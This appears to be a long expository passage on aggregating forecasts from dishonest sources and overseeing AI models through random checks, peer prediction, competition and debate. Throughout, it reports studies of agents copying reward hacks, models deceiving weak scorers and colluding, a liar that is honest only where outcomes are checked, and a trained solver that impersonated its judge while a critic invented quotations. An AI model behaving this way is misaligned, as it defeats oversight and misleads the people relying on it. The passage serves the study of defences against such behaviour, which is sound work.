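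Suppose yes and no are equally likely, honest experts are right 80% of the time, and one of ten experts is a liar. In the worst case, the nine honest experts err in a particular pattern. When the answer is yes, either all nine say yes or only one does. When it is no, either eight say yes or none does. Someone who knew this pattern and saw the nine honest reports would always be right. But the liar says no when the answer is yes and yes when it is no, so the ten reports include either nine yeses or one, whichever answer is correct. The best anyone can do then is follow the majority, which is wrong 22.5% of the time.

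Guo and Kong prove that no rule has a lower worst-case regret in absolute error, |f − y|, than the truncated mean, provided there are not too many liars. If an honest expert is wrong with probability e, the regret is

e(1 − γ)/(1 − 2γ) = e + eγ/(1 − 2γ).

The second term is what the liars add. It depends on their share and not on their number, so 1,000 liars in a panel of 10,000 do no more harm than one in a panel of ten. With e = 0.2 and even prior odds, the regrets are:

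| Share of liars | Plain average | Truncated mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 10% | 0.280 | 0.225 |
| 20% | 0.360 | 0.267 |
| 30% | 0.440 | 0.350 |
| 37.5% | 0.500 | 0.500 |

When 37.5% of the experts are liars, the truncated mean does no better than a guess, and above that share the best rule ignores the reports. The limit is below one-half because liars can support the wrong answers that some honest experts give. The truncated mean also requires an estimate of the number of liars, and its regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in that estimate.

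For squared error, the best rule is piecewise linear. In the panel of ten, it gives 0.225 if at most one expert says yes, 0.775 if at least nine do, and rises linearly in between. The regret that liars add grows at most in proportion to γ/(1 − 2γ)². Using this rule requires more knowledge than using the truncated mean, because its two end values depend on the prior and on the experts' accuracy. If neither is known, no rule has a lower worst-case regret than always answering 1/2, even when everyone is honest.

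A forecast of 0.775 is extremely cautious when all ten experts vote yes. Most of this caution comes from allowing for any correlation between the honest experts' errors. If those errors were independent, nine honest votes for yes would make the event almost certain.

Guo and Kong also tested their rules on 100 image classifiers, each trained on a random 20,000 of the same 50,000 pictures to predict whether a picture belonged to a given class, such as cats. When they added classifiers that always contradicted the honest majority, the piecewise-linear rule had a lower squared error than the plain average or a majority vote. When they instead added a few that answered at random, the plain average did better, because the piecewise-linear rule was too cautious.

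A majority vote came close to the best rule throughout, but the test was easy for it. If 90 of 100 honest classifiers label a picture correctly, it takes more than another 80 classifiers giving false reports to outvote them.

### When only one expert knows

The guarantees no longer hold when experts report probabilities and some know much more than others. Suppose one honest expert knows the answer is 1 and reports 1, the other honest experts know nothing and report 1/2, and a single liar reports 0. If the answer were 0, the informed expert would report 0 and the liar 1. The person combining the reports sees one 0, one 1 and 1/2 from everyone else in both cases, so no rule can do better than predicting 1/2.

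Guo and Kong use this example to prove that a single liar can raise the lowest achievable regret to 0.25, however many honest experts there are and even if their signals are independent given the outcome. For two honest experts with such signals, the log-odds pool had a regret of only 0.0226. With m possible answers instead of two, m − 1 liars are enough.

When sources see different information, trimming can discard the most valuable report even if nobody lies. Suppose four doctors report a probability of 0.1 and a fifth, the only one who has seen a scan, reports 0.95. The truncated mean, which drops the highest and lowest reports before averaging, is 0.1. The fifth doctor's report is dropped because it is far from the others, as a false report might be.

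The harm that k liars can do depends on how much k honest experts can change the correct forecast. Let S be the largest possible gap between the correct forecasts for two sets of honest reports that differ in at most k places. Guo and Kong prove that the lowest achievable regret is between αS²/4 and S², where α is the probability of the rarest set of reports. A single liar can therefore badly mislead a panel that benefits greatly from one member's private evidence, unless that evidence matters only in very rare cases.

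One dishonest source can greatly reduce accuracy. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) arranged seven older language models in three layers to answer hard questions about a long passage. Six saw only parts of the passage and sent arguments forward, and the last had to answer without seeing any of it. With honest helpers, the last model was right 92.8% of the time. When one helper argued for a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 44.3%, not far above the 37.9% it scored with no help. This was the worst case they found, and the honest helpers had been told the correct answers, so the drop is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use. They also found that the system was more vulnerable when the passage was split than when every helper had the full text.

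### When the liars are a majority

With only two parties, such as a doctor and an AI model, dropping the highest and lowest reports leaves none. If one reports 0.9 and the other 0.2, the numbers alone don't show which is false. The same problem arises in any group once half the reports may be false. In *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016), Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant point out that the false half can be an exact copy of the honest half, shifted by some amount. The best possible result is then a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. A few verified cases can show which one.

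Even a large group can have a dishonest majority if its members are not independent. If six of ten reports come from copies of one model, and that model gives false answers to some kind of question, the dishonest share rises from 0 to 60% when such a question comes up. A rule designed for one or two liars would then discard some of the honest reports and keep most of the false ones.

AI agents can also pick up bad behavior from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code merely to pass a test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% did, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

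In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbors, and one planted agent always cheated. The share of the others who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbor and 2% among the rest. Trimming reports based on the share of cheaters at the start would soon have removed far too few.

False work still influenced agents after it was rejected. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the team's record cheated too. Trimming has the same weakness, because those who read a false report still remember it after it is removed from the average. Warnings from honest agents worked better, keeping cheating in the networks at 12% instead of 30%.

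Vaid studied code rather than forecasts, used one OpenAI model for most of the experiments and usually planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The results therefore show that agents can be honest in separate tests and dishonest together, but not how often false reports would spread in practice. Testing agents one at a time is not a safe way to estimate how many in a group will lie. Collecting every report before the agents see one another's work would block this kind of spread, but it wouldn't help if they all had the same flaw from the start.

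### Honest only when it counts

A correction learned from past cases can undo lies that follow a stable pattern, just as it can undo a fixed amount of overconfidence or sycophancy. For example, if a party always reports the opposite of what it believes, the learned correction converts a report of 0.2 to 0.8.

A liar that varies its pattern of lies is harder to handle. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, consider a forecaster who weights two experts by their past accuracy. One expert is honest and right with probability μ, while the other knows every answer and wants the forecaster to fail. After a lie has lowered its weight, the liar's best approach is to tell the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which restores the liar's weight, and then lie again.

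If μ is 0.8, following the honest expert alone gives an average absolute error of 0.2. The liar can push the forecaster's long-run error above this, but never above 1 − μ², or 0.36. An adaptive version of the weighting method brings it back to 0.2. With two experts, the earlier guarantee for multiplicative weights keeps the forecaster's total squared error at most 2 log 2, or about 1.4, above the honest expert's, over any number of cases. Learned weights can therefore limit the damage from a lying expert, as long as every outcome eventually becomes known.

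Weights and corrections learned from an expert's record cannot protect against one who lies only when the outcome will never be known. Suppose the outcomes of 900 cases become known and those of another 100 never do. An expert whose signal is right 80% of the time reports honestly on the 900, where its average squared error is 0.16, and reports the opposite of its belief on the 100, where its average squared error is 0.52. Always answering 1/2 would have given 0.25. The expert's visible record is identical to that of one who is honest throughout, so more data of the same kind would only increase confidence in the liar.

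The liar has to know which cases are safe to lie about. This may be easy if outcomes become known only for routine cases, or if test questions look different from real ones.

### What random checks can bound

Choosing which reports to verify at random, after they are all in, keeps sources from knowing in advance which ones will be checked. If a share f of the reports is false, the chance that m random checks all miss them is about (1 − f)^m. With f = 1% and m = 300, this is about 5%. So if 300 checks find no false reports, that is good evidence that fewer than 1% of the reports are false, whether there were 10,000 reports or a million.

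This assumes that a check can recognize a lie. An event can happen after an honest forecast of 0.2, so checking probabilities requires comparing forecasts with outcomes over many cases. Every case must also have a chance of being checked, because a party can still lie about cases where the truth can never be established.

Random checks can reveal which group to trust even when most sources are lying. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) study this problem in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, where a manager wants to pick the best items from a collection using ratings by many people, most of whom may be colluding. The honest raters roughly agree, so they form a large group with similar ratings. If 20% of raters are honest, there can be at most five separate groups of that size. After all the ratings are in, the manager judges a few random items and keeps the group whose ratings best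 match those judgments.

The number of items the manager must judge does not grow with the size of the collection. Without any such judgments, a dishonest majority could copy the honest raters' pattern with the items shuffled, and nobody could tell which pattern was real. The method requires honest raters to make independent errors, which copies of one model would not do.

It may seem wasteful to keep checking a party with a good record. But when outcomes and reports can follow any pattern, Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, explain that the best policy is to toss a coin before each check, whatever the record. They cite a result that with m checks in n rounds and N parties to choose from, the expected number of extra mistakes compared with the best party can be at least

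c · n√(log(N − 1)/m)

for some constant c. To halve the mistakes per round, one therefore needs four times as many checks.

Castro and colleagues use fewer checks in easier conditions by concentrating them on cases where the parties disagree. If A is the weighted share of parties predicting yes, their method checks with a probability of roughly 4A(1 − A). This is 1 when the parties are evenly split, 0.36 when they are split 90 to 10, and close to 0 when they all agree. The method keeps the same worst-case guarantee as checking every case. But the guarantee compares the forecaster with the best of the parties, so it gives little protection if they all tell the same lie, and the method would almost never check colluding parties who always agree.

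Random checks give guarantees only about totals or averages. If a party lies once in 10,000 cases, 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding the lie, and a 95% chance would take 9,500 checks. A party may need only one lie if one case matters far more than the rest, such as whether a new system is safe to release. Checking the most important cases more often helps only if the checker can recognize them in advance and find out the truth about them before acting.

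## Can incentives make a better-informed party report honestly?

Random checks can expose some false reports. Payments can also make honesty the most profitable choice. For an AI model, the incentive is usually a training reward, a number the model is trained to increase.

Squared error works as such a payment when someone eventually learns the outcome. A forecaster who believes the probability is p but reports x has an expected squared error of

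p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when x = p. Every proper scoring rule has this property, and market scoring rules use it to pay traders.

A lie therefore reduces the average payment by (x − p)², which may be very little. Suppose a drug company receives $100 minus $100 times its model's squared error for forecasting whether a drug will help a patient, and the doctor prescribes the drug if the forecast is at least 0.5. If the model's true forecast is 0.3, reporting 0.5 costs the company $4 on average, so lying is profitable if a prescription is worth more than $4 to it. If a prescription is worth $1,000, both $100 amounts must rise to $25,000 to deter this lie. Even then, reporting 0.5 instead of 0.49 would cost only $2.50 on average. No finite payment deters lies when the true forecast is close enough to the threshold, although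 those lies also do the least harm.

Proper scoring rules also fail if nobody ever learns the outcome.

### Scoring one report against another

*Peer prediction* doesn't need a known outcome. It scores a report by how well it helps to predict another party's report. A common version pays

log Pr(peer's report | your report) − log Pr(peer's report),

where a separate scorer supplies both probabilities.

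Suppose the prior is 1/2 and you and a peer have independent signals that are each right 80% of the time. The signals match in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. Before seeing your report, the scorer assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of your peer's two possible reports. Afterwards, it assigns 0.68 to the one that matches yours and 0.32 to the other. A match therefore earns log(0.68/0.5), or 0.31, and a mismatch earns log(0.32/0.5), or −0.45.

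| Your report | Your peer's report | Your average score |
|---|---|---|
| Your signal | Its signal | 0.066 |
| The opposite of your signal | Its signal | −0.205 |
| Always yes | Its signal | −0.069 |
| The opposite of your signal | The opposite of its signal | 0.066 |
| Always yes | Always yes | 0.307, or 0 if the scorer expects it |

If your peer is honest, you do best by being honest too, so honesty is an equilibrium. But if you both reverse your reports, they still match 68% of the time and you each still earn 0.066. With an uneven prior, reversing would earn as much as honesty only if the scorer expected it.

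If both parties always say yes and the scorer doesn't expect it, they earn nearly five times as much as honest parties. Once the scorer notices the pattern, it pays them nothing, because their reports no longer change its prediction. The scorer's probabilities must therefore reflect how the parties actually behave.

When the scorer's probabilities are right, the average score measures how much information the two reports carry about each other. Distorting or withholding a signal cannot increase that amount, so no equilibrium has a higher average score than honest reporting. But peer prediction therefore rewards only evidence related to what others report. If two parties hold the bits in the XOR example, neither bit helps to predict the other. Both parties score zero on average whether they report honestly, lie or stay silent, even though the two bits together determine the outcome.

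The *Bayesian Truth Serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, gets the necessary probabilities from the respondents. Each person gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be. An answer earns

log(its actual share / the geometric mean of its predicted shares),

and a separate payment rewards accurate predictions. The surprisingly popular rule uses the same two questions to select an answer instead of to pay people.

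In the earlier example about the capital of Pennsylvania, 35% of people said no and the geometric mean of the predictions for that share was 23%, so answering no earns 0.41 and answering yes earns −0.16. Before knowing these results, someone who thinks the answer is no expects to earn 0.15 by saying no and −0.09 by saying yes. Someone who thinks it is yes expects 0.01 for saying yes and −0.27 for saying no. Each does best by answering honestly if everyone else does. The standard proof assumes a large crowd with a common prior, and honesty is again not the only equilibrium.

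### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to written answers. The scorer is a language model, which assigns a probability to any text. For each question, a participant s with answer A_s gets the total

sum over participants t and scorers j of [log Pr_j(A_t | A_s) − log Pr_j(A_t)].

A known theorem establishes that if all participants and scorers share a prior, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payoff. The theorem also covers the scorers' honesty because they are paid separately for accurate probabilities.

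Different models may not share a prior. A new theorem by Qiu and colleagues allows priors to differ if there are enough participants and scorers drawn from the same population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain much by lying. With four possible answers, fairly mild differences between priors, and a gain from lying of at most 0.1, the formula can require about 1,500 participants and as many scorers.

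In their training experiment, they first trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, and its accuracy fell. Four other copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, then answered questions from 85 subject areas. SmolLM, which has only 0.135 billion parameters, scored the answers. They then trained the first model to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones, which restored most of its lost accuracy. This worked better than training it on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter AI judge that rated each answer directly.

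In a second set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues tested how well scores distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones. AI judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the scorer, and generally worked better as the gap grew. Their explanation is that a weak scorer relies heavily on one answer to predict another, so a misleading answer makes the scorer's prediction much worse and gets a lower score.

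The scores are noisy on individual questions. Across 36 pairings of scorer and participant, the honest answer outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions. The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

A stronger scorer can reverse the relationship between scores and correctness. The correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter scorer but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter scorer, so correct answers tended to score lower with the larger model. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the scorer by testing candidates on questions with known answers. In practice, peer prediction therefore still needs some verified answers, although far fewer than if every answer had to be verified.

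### Collusion and shared mistakes

The theorems show that a single party gains little or nothing by lying when the others are honest, but they don't rule out gains from lying together. Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four with one, two or three deceptive members. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, deceptive answers outscored honest ones once at least half the group was deceptive. A much smaller scorer still scored honest answers higher in an evenly split group but gave mixed results with three deceivers.

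These deceivers had similar instructions but did not coordinate their answers. Models that could agree on a false story, or on a code for recognizing each other, would be harder to catch. Trimming has a similar weakness, since it also fails once liars outnumber honest parties.

Shared mistakes can make a dishonest report score higher than an honest one, even without collusion. Suppose two models see the same hint, which is right on 80% of questions. The first model also has the true answer, while the second reports the hint. Suppose also that the scorer expects the first model to tell the truth. The first model then earns 0.19 on average if it answers honestly. If it always repeats the hint, even when the hint is wrong, it earns 0.47 because its report always matches the second model's.

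The equilibrium theorem avoids this problem by assuming that each party's answer conveys everything it knows. A long written answer could come close to that by giving the truth and explaining why others will get it wrong. The answers in the experiments were usually 300 to 1,000 words long, which left room for such an explanation, but a bare forecast has no room for one. The problem is likely to be common, since language models often choose the same wrong option.

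Qiu and colleagues tested whether peer prediction merely rewards answers that resemble the majority's. Peer prediction still worked with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants from three model families, and against a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. All the models were from 2024 or earlier, and none was trying to exploit the scorer.

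### Competition among misaligned advisers

Competition might control an adviser who cares about what the user does. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user, Alice, who can consult several AI providers. Each provider gets some utility Uᵢ(a, y) from her action a when the true state of the world is y, and Alice gets u(a, y). No provider needs to have goals close to hers. They require only that some weighted average of the providers' utilities is close to Alice's, apart from a constant:

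|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every a and y,

where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

The main example is a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are three drugs, each made by a different company. Each company cares about the patient but gets a bonus of 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its own drug. The average of the companies' utilities is the patient's benefit plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor chooses, so their biases cancel out and ε is 0.

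The biases don't cancel if some patients need no drug. The average bonus is then 0.1 for prescribing any drug and 0 for prescribing nothing. Even the best weights leave an ε of 0.05, because all three companies prefer selling a drug to selling none. Adding more drug companies reduces this error only if the average bonus falls.

Collina and colleagues prove three main results about the equilibria in which no provider would gain by changing only its own model:

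- **Alice uses all the advice as well as possible.** If a perfectly aligned adviser could help her find the best action given her information and the providers', she gets at least the utility of that action minus 2ε.
- **Alice follows simple rules.** She honestly states how good she expects each action to be, and chooses better-looking actions more often without always choosing the best. If the signals are substitutes, she gets close to the utility of acting on everyone's information.
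- **Alice tests the providers and hires only the best one.** She gets at least what a perfectly aligned adviser would give her, minus 2ε, with no assumption about how the signals fit together.

The proof for hiring one provider starts by supposing that Alice gets much less utility than an aligned adviser would give her. Any provider could then get Alice to hire it by switching to an aligned model. In equilibrium, this switch would not raise any provider's utility, so it would not raise the weighted average of the providers' utilities either. That average is within ε of Alice's utility, apart from a constant, so the switch could not raise her utility by more than 2ε.

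In the drug example, suppose each drug cures a third of the patients and does nothing for the rest. If Alice hires a company that always recommends its own drug, a rival's utility is only 0.33, from the third of patients who are cured. If the rival offered honest advice, Alice would hire it instead, every patient would be cured, and the rival would sell its own drug to a third of them. Its utility would rise to 1 + 0.3/3 = 1.1, so the biased company could not keep Alice as a client.

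The guarantee for the simple rules is much weaker in practice because it relies on the rectangle-substitutes theorem, whose bound is loose. With two possible actions, utilities between 0 and 1, and a 10% chance of failing to agree, the guarantee doesn't cover conversations shorter than 60 million rounds.

### Does the market contain the right mixture of biases?

Collina and colleagues first tested whether a weighted combination of imperfect models can come close to a user's preferences. They wrote a prompt to represent a person judging ethical scenarios and had another model rephrase it 100 times. The best weighted combination of the resulting models had a squared error 52% lower than the best single model's. For average human ratings of movies, it was about 71% lower. The plain average did worse than the best single model on movies, so the weights mattered. Combinations of nine language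 models also came closer to individual people's answers in opinion polls than the best single model did.

These tests support the idea that different errors can cancel, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error that matters in the relevant outcomes, while the tests measured average error. A market could do well on thousands of movies and still have a shared bias in the one decision where that bias does serious harm. Rephrasing one prompt also probably produces more varied errors than real companies would if they trained on similar data.

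Collina and colleagues show that if each provider aims for the user's true utility but makes independent random errors, the plain average across enough providers comes close to that utility. With ten actions and ten states, their bound requires 415 providers to keep the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. Fewer may be enough with well-chosen weights, but real markets have only a handful of leading developers, and their models' errors are correlated.

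The researchers also simulated small markets with up to six providers and nine actions. Alice's utility was never below the predicted minimum and was often well above it. Adding a second provider usually helped a lot. But the researchers computed equilibria directly or let providers improve their offers until none could do better, so they didn't test whether real companies would behave this way.

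Several other assumptions could fail:

- **Commitment.** Each provider fixes how its model will respond before Alice uses it. An AI agent that remembers earlier conversations or changes over time could behave well during a trial and differently afterwards.
- **Equilibrium play.** Providers must find their best strategies in a very complicated game, and Alice must judge correctly how useful each model is. That is difficult if she never learns whether its advice was right.
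- **Equal access to evidence.** All providers see the same information in the model. If only one company has certain trial data, a rival cannot win Alice over by revealing it.
- **No collusion.** The theorems consider only providers that change strategy alone. If the three drug companies conspired to maximize their total utility, they would still recommend the right drug, because the bonuses always total 0.3. But they would jointly recommend drugs to some patients who needed none.

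### Debate before a less informed judge

Debate gives two AI systems directly opposed goals. In the version that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, the systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge, human or AI, picks the winner. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a dispute over a large software change. The critic says that one function gives a wrong result. The code's author traces the function step by step, and the critic objects to one step, which calls a software library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is in use, which the judge can check without understanding the rest of the code. If each exchange halves the disputed part, an argument with a million steps comes down to one step after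 20 exchanges.

In theory, this greatly extends what a judge can decide. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) recounts that debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the problem. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes. But the result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, and the paper argues that the theory should focus on what debaters can learn to do.

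Debate can also reveal evidence that the judge hasn't seen. If both debaters have read the same document and one misquotes it or leaves out an important passage, the other can point this out. The judge benefits even if the signals are complements, since an honest debater can present them together.

This doesn't work for evidence that only one debater has. In the XOR example, suppose each debater sees one bit and wants to win for its assigned side. Neither can refute the other's claim about the bit it didn't see, so each will say whatever helps its case, and the judge learns nothing from either. Debate is therefore better at passing shared evidence to a judge than at pooling the debaters' private evidence.

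### Arguments that are too costly to check

An honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a very large product of two primes. A dishonest debater claims the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime. But the honest debater would have to find a factor to say which range contains one, and that could take an infeasible amount of computing. Further rounds don't help, because each one only divides a range into smaller ones.

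*Prover-estimator debate* changes what the honest debater has to do. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each without having to find the error. Alice then picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. If she is right, her reward is proportional to how far off Bob's probability was. At the end, the remaining probability is compared with a human judgment.

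Suppose Alice divides her false claim into ten smaller ones, only one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that the whole claim is false and that each part is 90% likely to be true. If Alice picks a part that is true, Bob's probability is off by only 0.1. If she divides that part the same way in the next round, his probability is off by about 0.01, so she cannot earn much without finding the false part herself.

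The protocol can also reject true claims, because Bob can express a small doubt about every part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a true argument to be *stable*, meaning that if each part has a probability of error of at most ε, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρε. If two-thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. An argument that fails if any one of 100 steps fails has a ρ of 100.

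The main theorem covers debates with d levels of subdivision. An honest Alice who has a stable argument and knows the answer to every part can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. Against any dishonest Alice, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward to almost nothing on questions she answers wrongly, even if her arguments are unstable.

Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but the extra amount doesn't depend on how hard her smaller claims are to settle. It grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts at each level, which is about a billion for ten parts. The guaranteed reward for honesty can also be tiny, about 0.0002 with ρ = 4 and five levels. The current proof, dated July 2026, corrects an error in how an earlier version defined stability.

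### What happens in experiments?

The clearest successes come from debates about a passage the judge cannot read. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes the usual design, in which two models read the passage and argue for different answers to a question about it, and the judge sees only their arguments. The standard comparison is *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate. Many human judges erred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

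That comparison makes consultancy look worse than a typical AI adviser, which can give the answer it believes. The benefit of debate also shrinks when the judge can read the passage. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) infer in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the earlier gains came from debaters retrieving evidence for the judge rather than from better checking of arguments.

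In most of the newest experiments, the judge has the same information as the debaters but less skill or expertise. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

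The improvement within the debate group was statistically significant, but the percentages are based on only 92 people. The debate group's final accuracy was not clearly above the 50% expected from guessing or the consultancy group's accuracy. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. Combining several people's votes after a debate, weighted by confidence, gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%.

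The results for AI judges were mixed. When Carro and colleagues didn't tell the judges what to believe beforehand, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%. A high score after a debate therefore doesn't show that the debate helped. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that AI judges with assigned personas were 78.5% accurate with debate, compared with 70.1% for people, but the AI and human judges may have differed in accuracy before the debate.

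Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for some of the mixed results. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed as a critic, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score weighted recognizing correct solutions and recognizing incorrect ones equally. Adding the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points for three pairs and made almost no difference for the other two.

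The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarizing them. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. A full debate with further rebuttals had no measurable advantage over a single independent critique. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs. Critique also requires the two systems to disagree when one is wrong. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) holds debates about images only when two models give different answers, so it doesn't examine the mistakes they share.

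### Training models to debate

A model trained to persuade a judge may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic can prevent this. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems using verdicts from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the debate version, the same model learned both to solve problems and to criticize solutions. The solver's reward was r, the fraction of the judge's votes that marked the solution correct, and the critic's reward was 1 − r.

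Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its answers did this by 30% of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
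| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on correct answers. The gain at the peak was small, but avoiding the later decline may matter more, because a developer without known answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

Rewarding the critic didn't make it honest, because it earned more whenever the judge rejected a correct solution. It learned to attack these solutions even though Kenton and colleagues had told it to confirm them. In early tests with no length limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques that the judge found convincing. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also left less room to explain subtle errors.

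With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate, although the solver's replies became more aggressive. The judge could see every problem in full, so it could in principle check the critic's quotations. A judge who cannot see the evidence would have to rely on the other debater to expose invented quotations.

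Kenton and colleagues also used known answers to reward the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic learned this slowly, even though it could learn to recognize correct solutions accurately when trained to judge them itself. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change, or too noisy, for the critic to learn how to persuade the judge of the truth.
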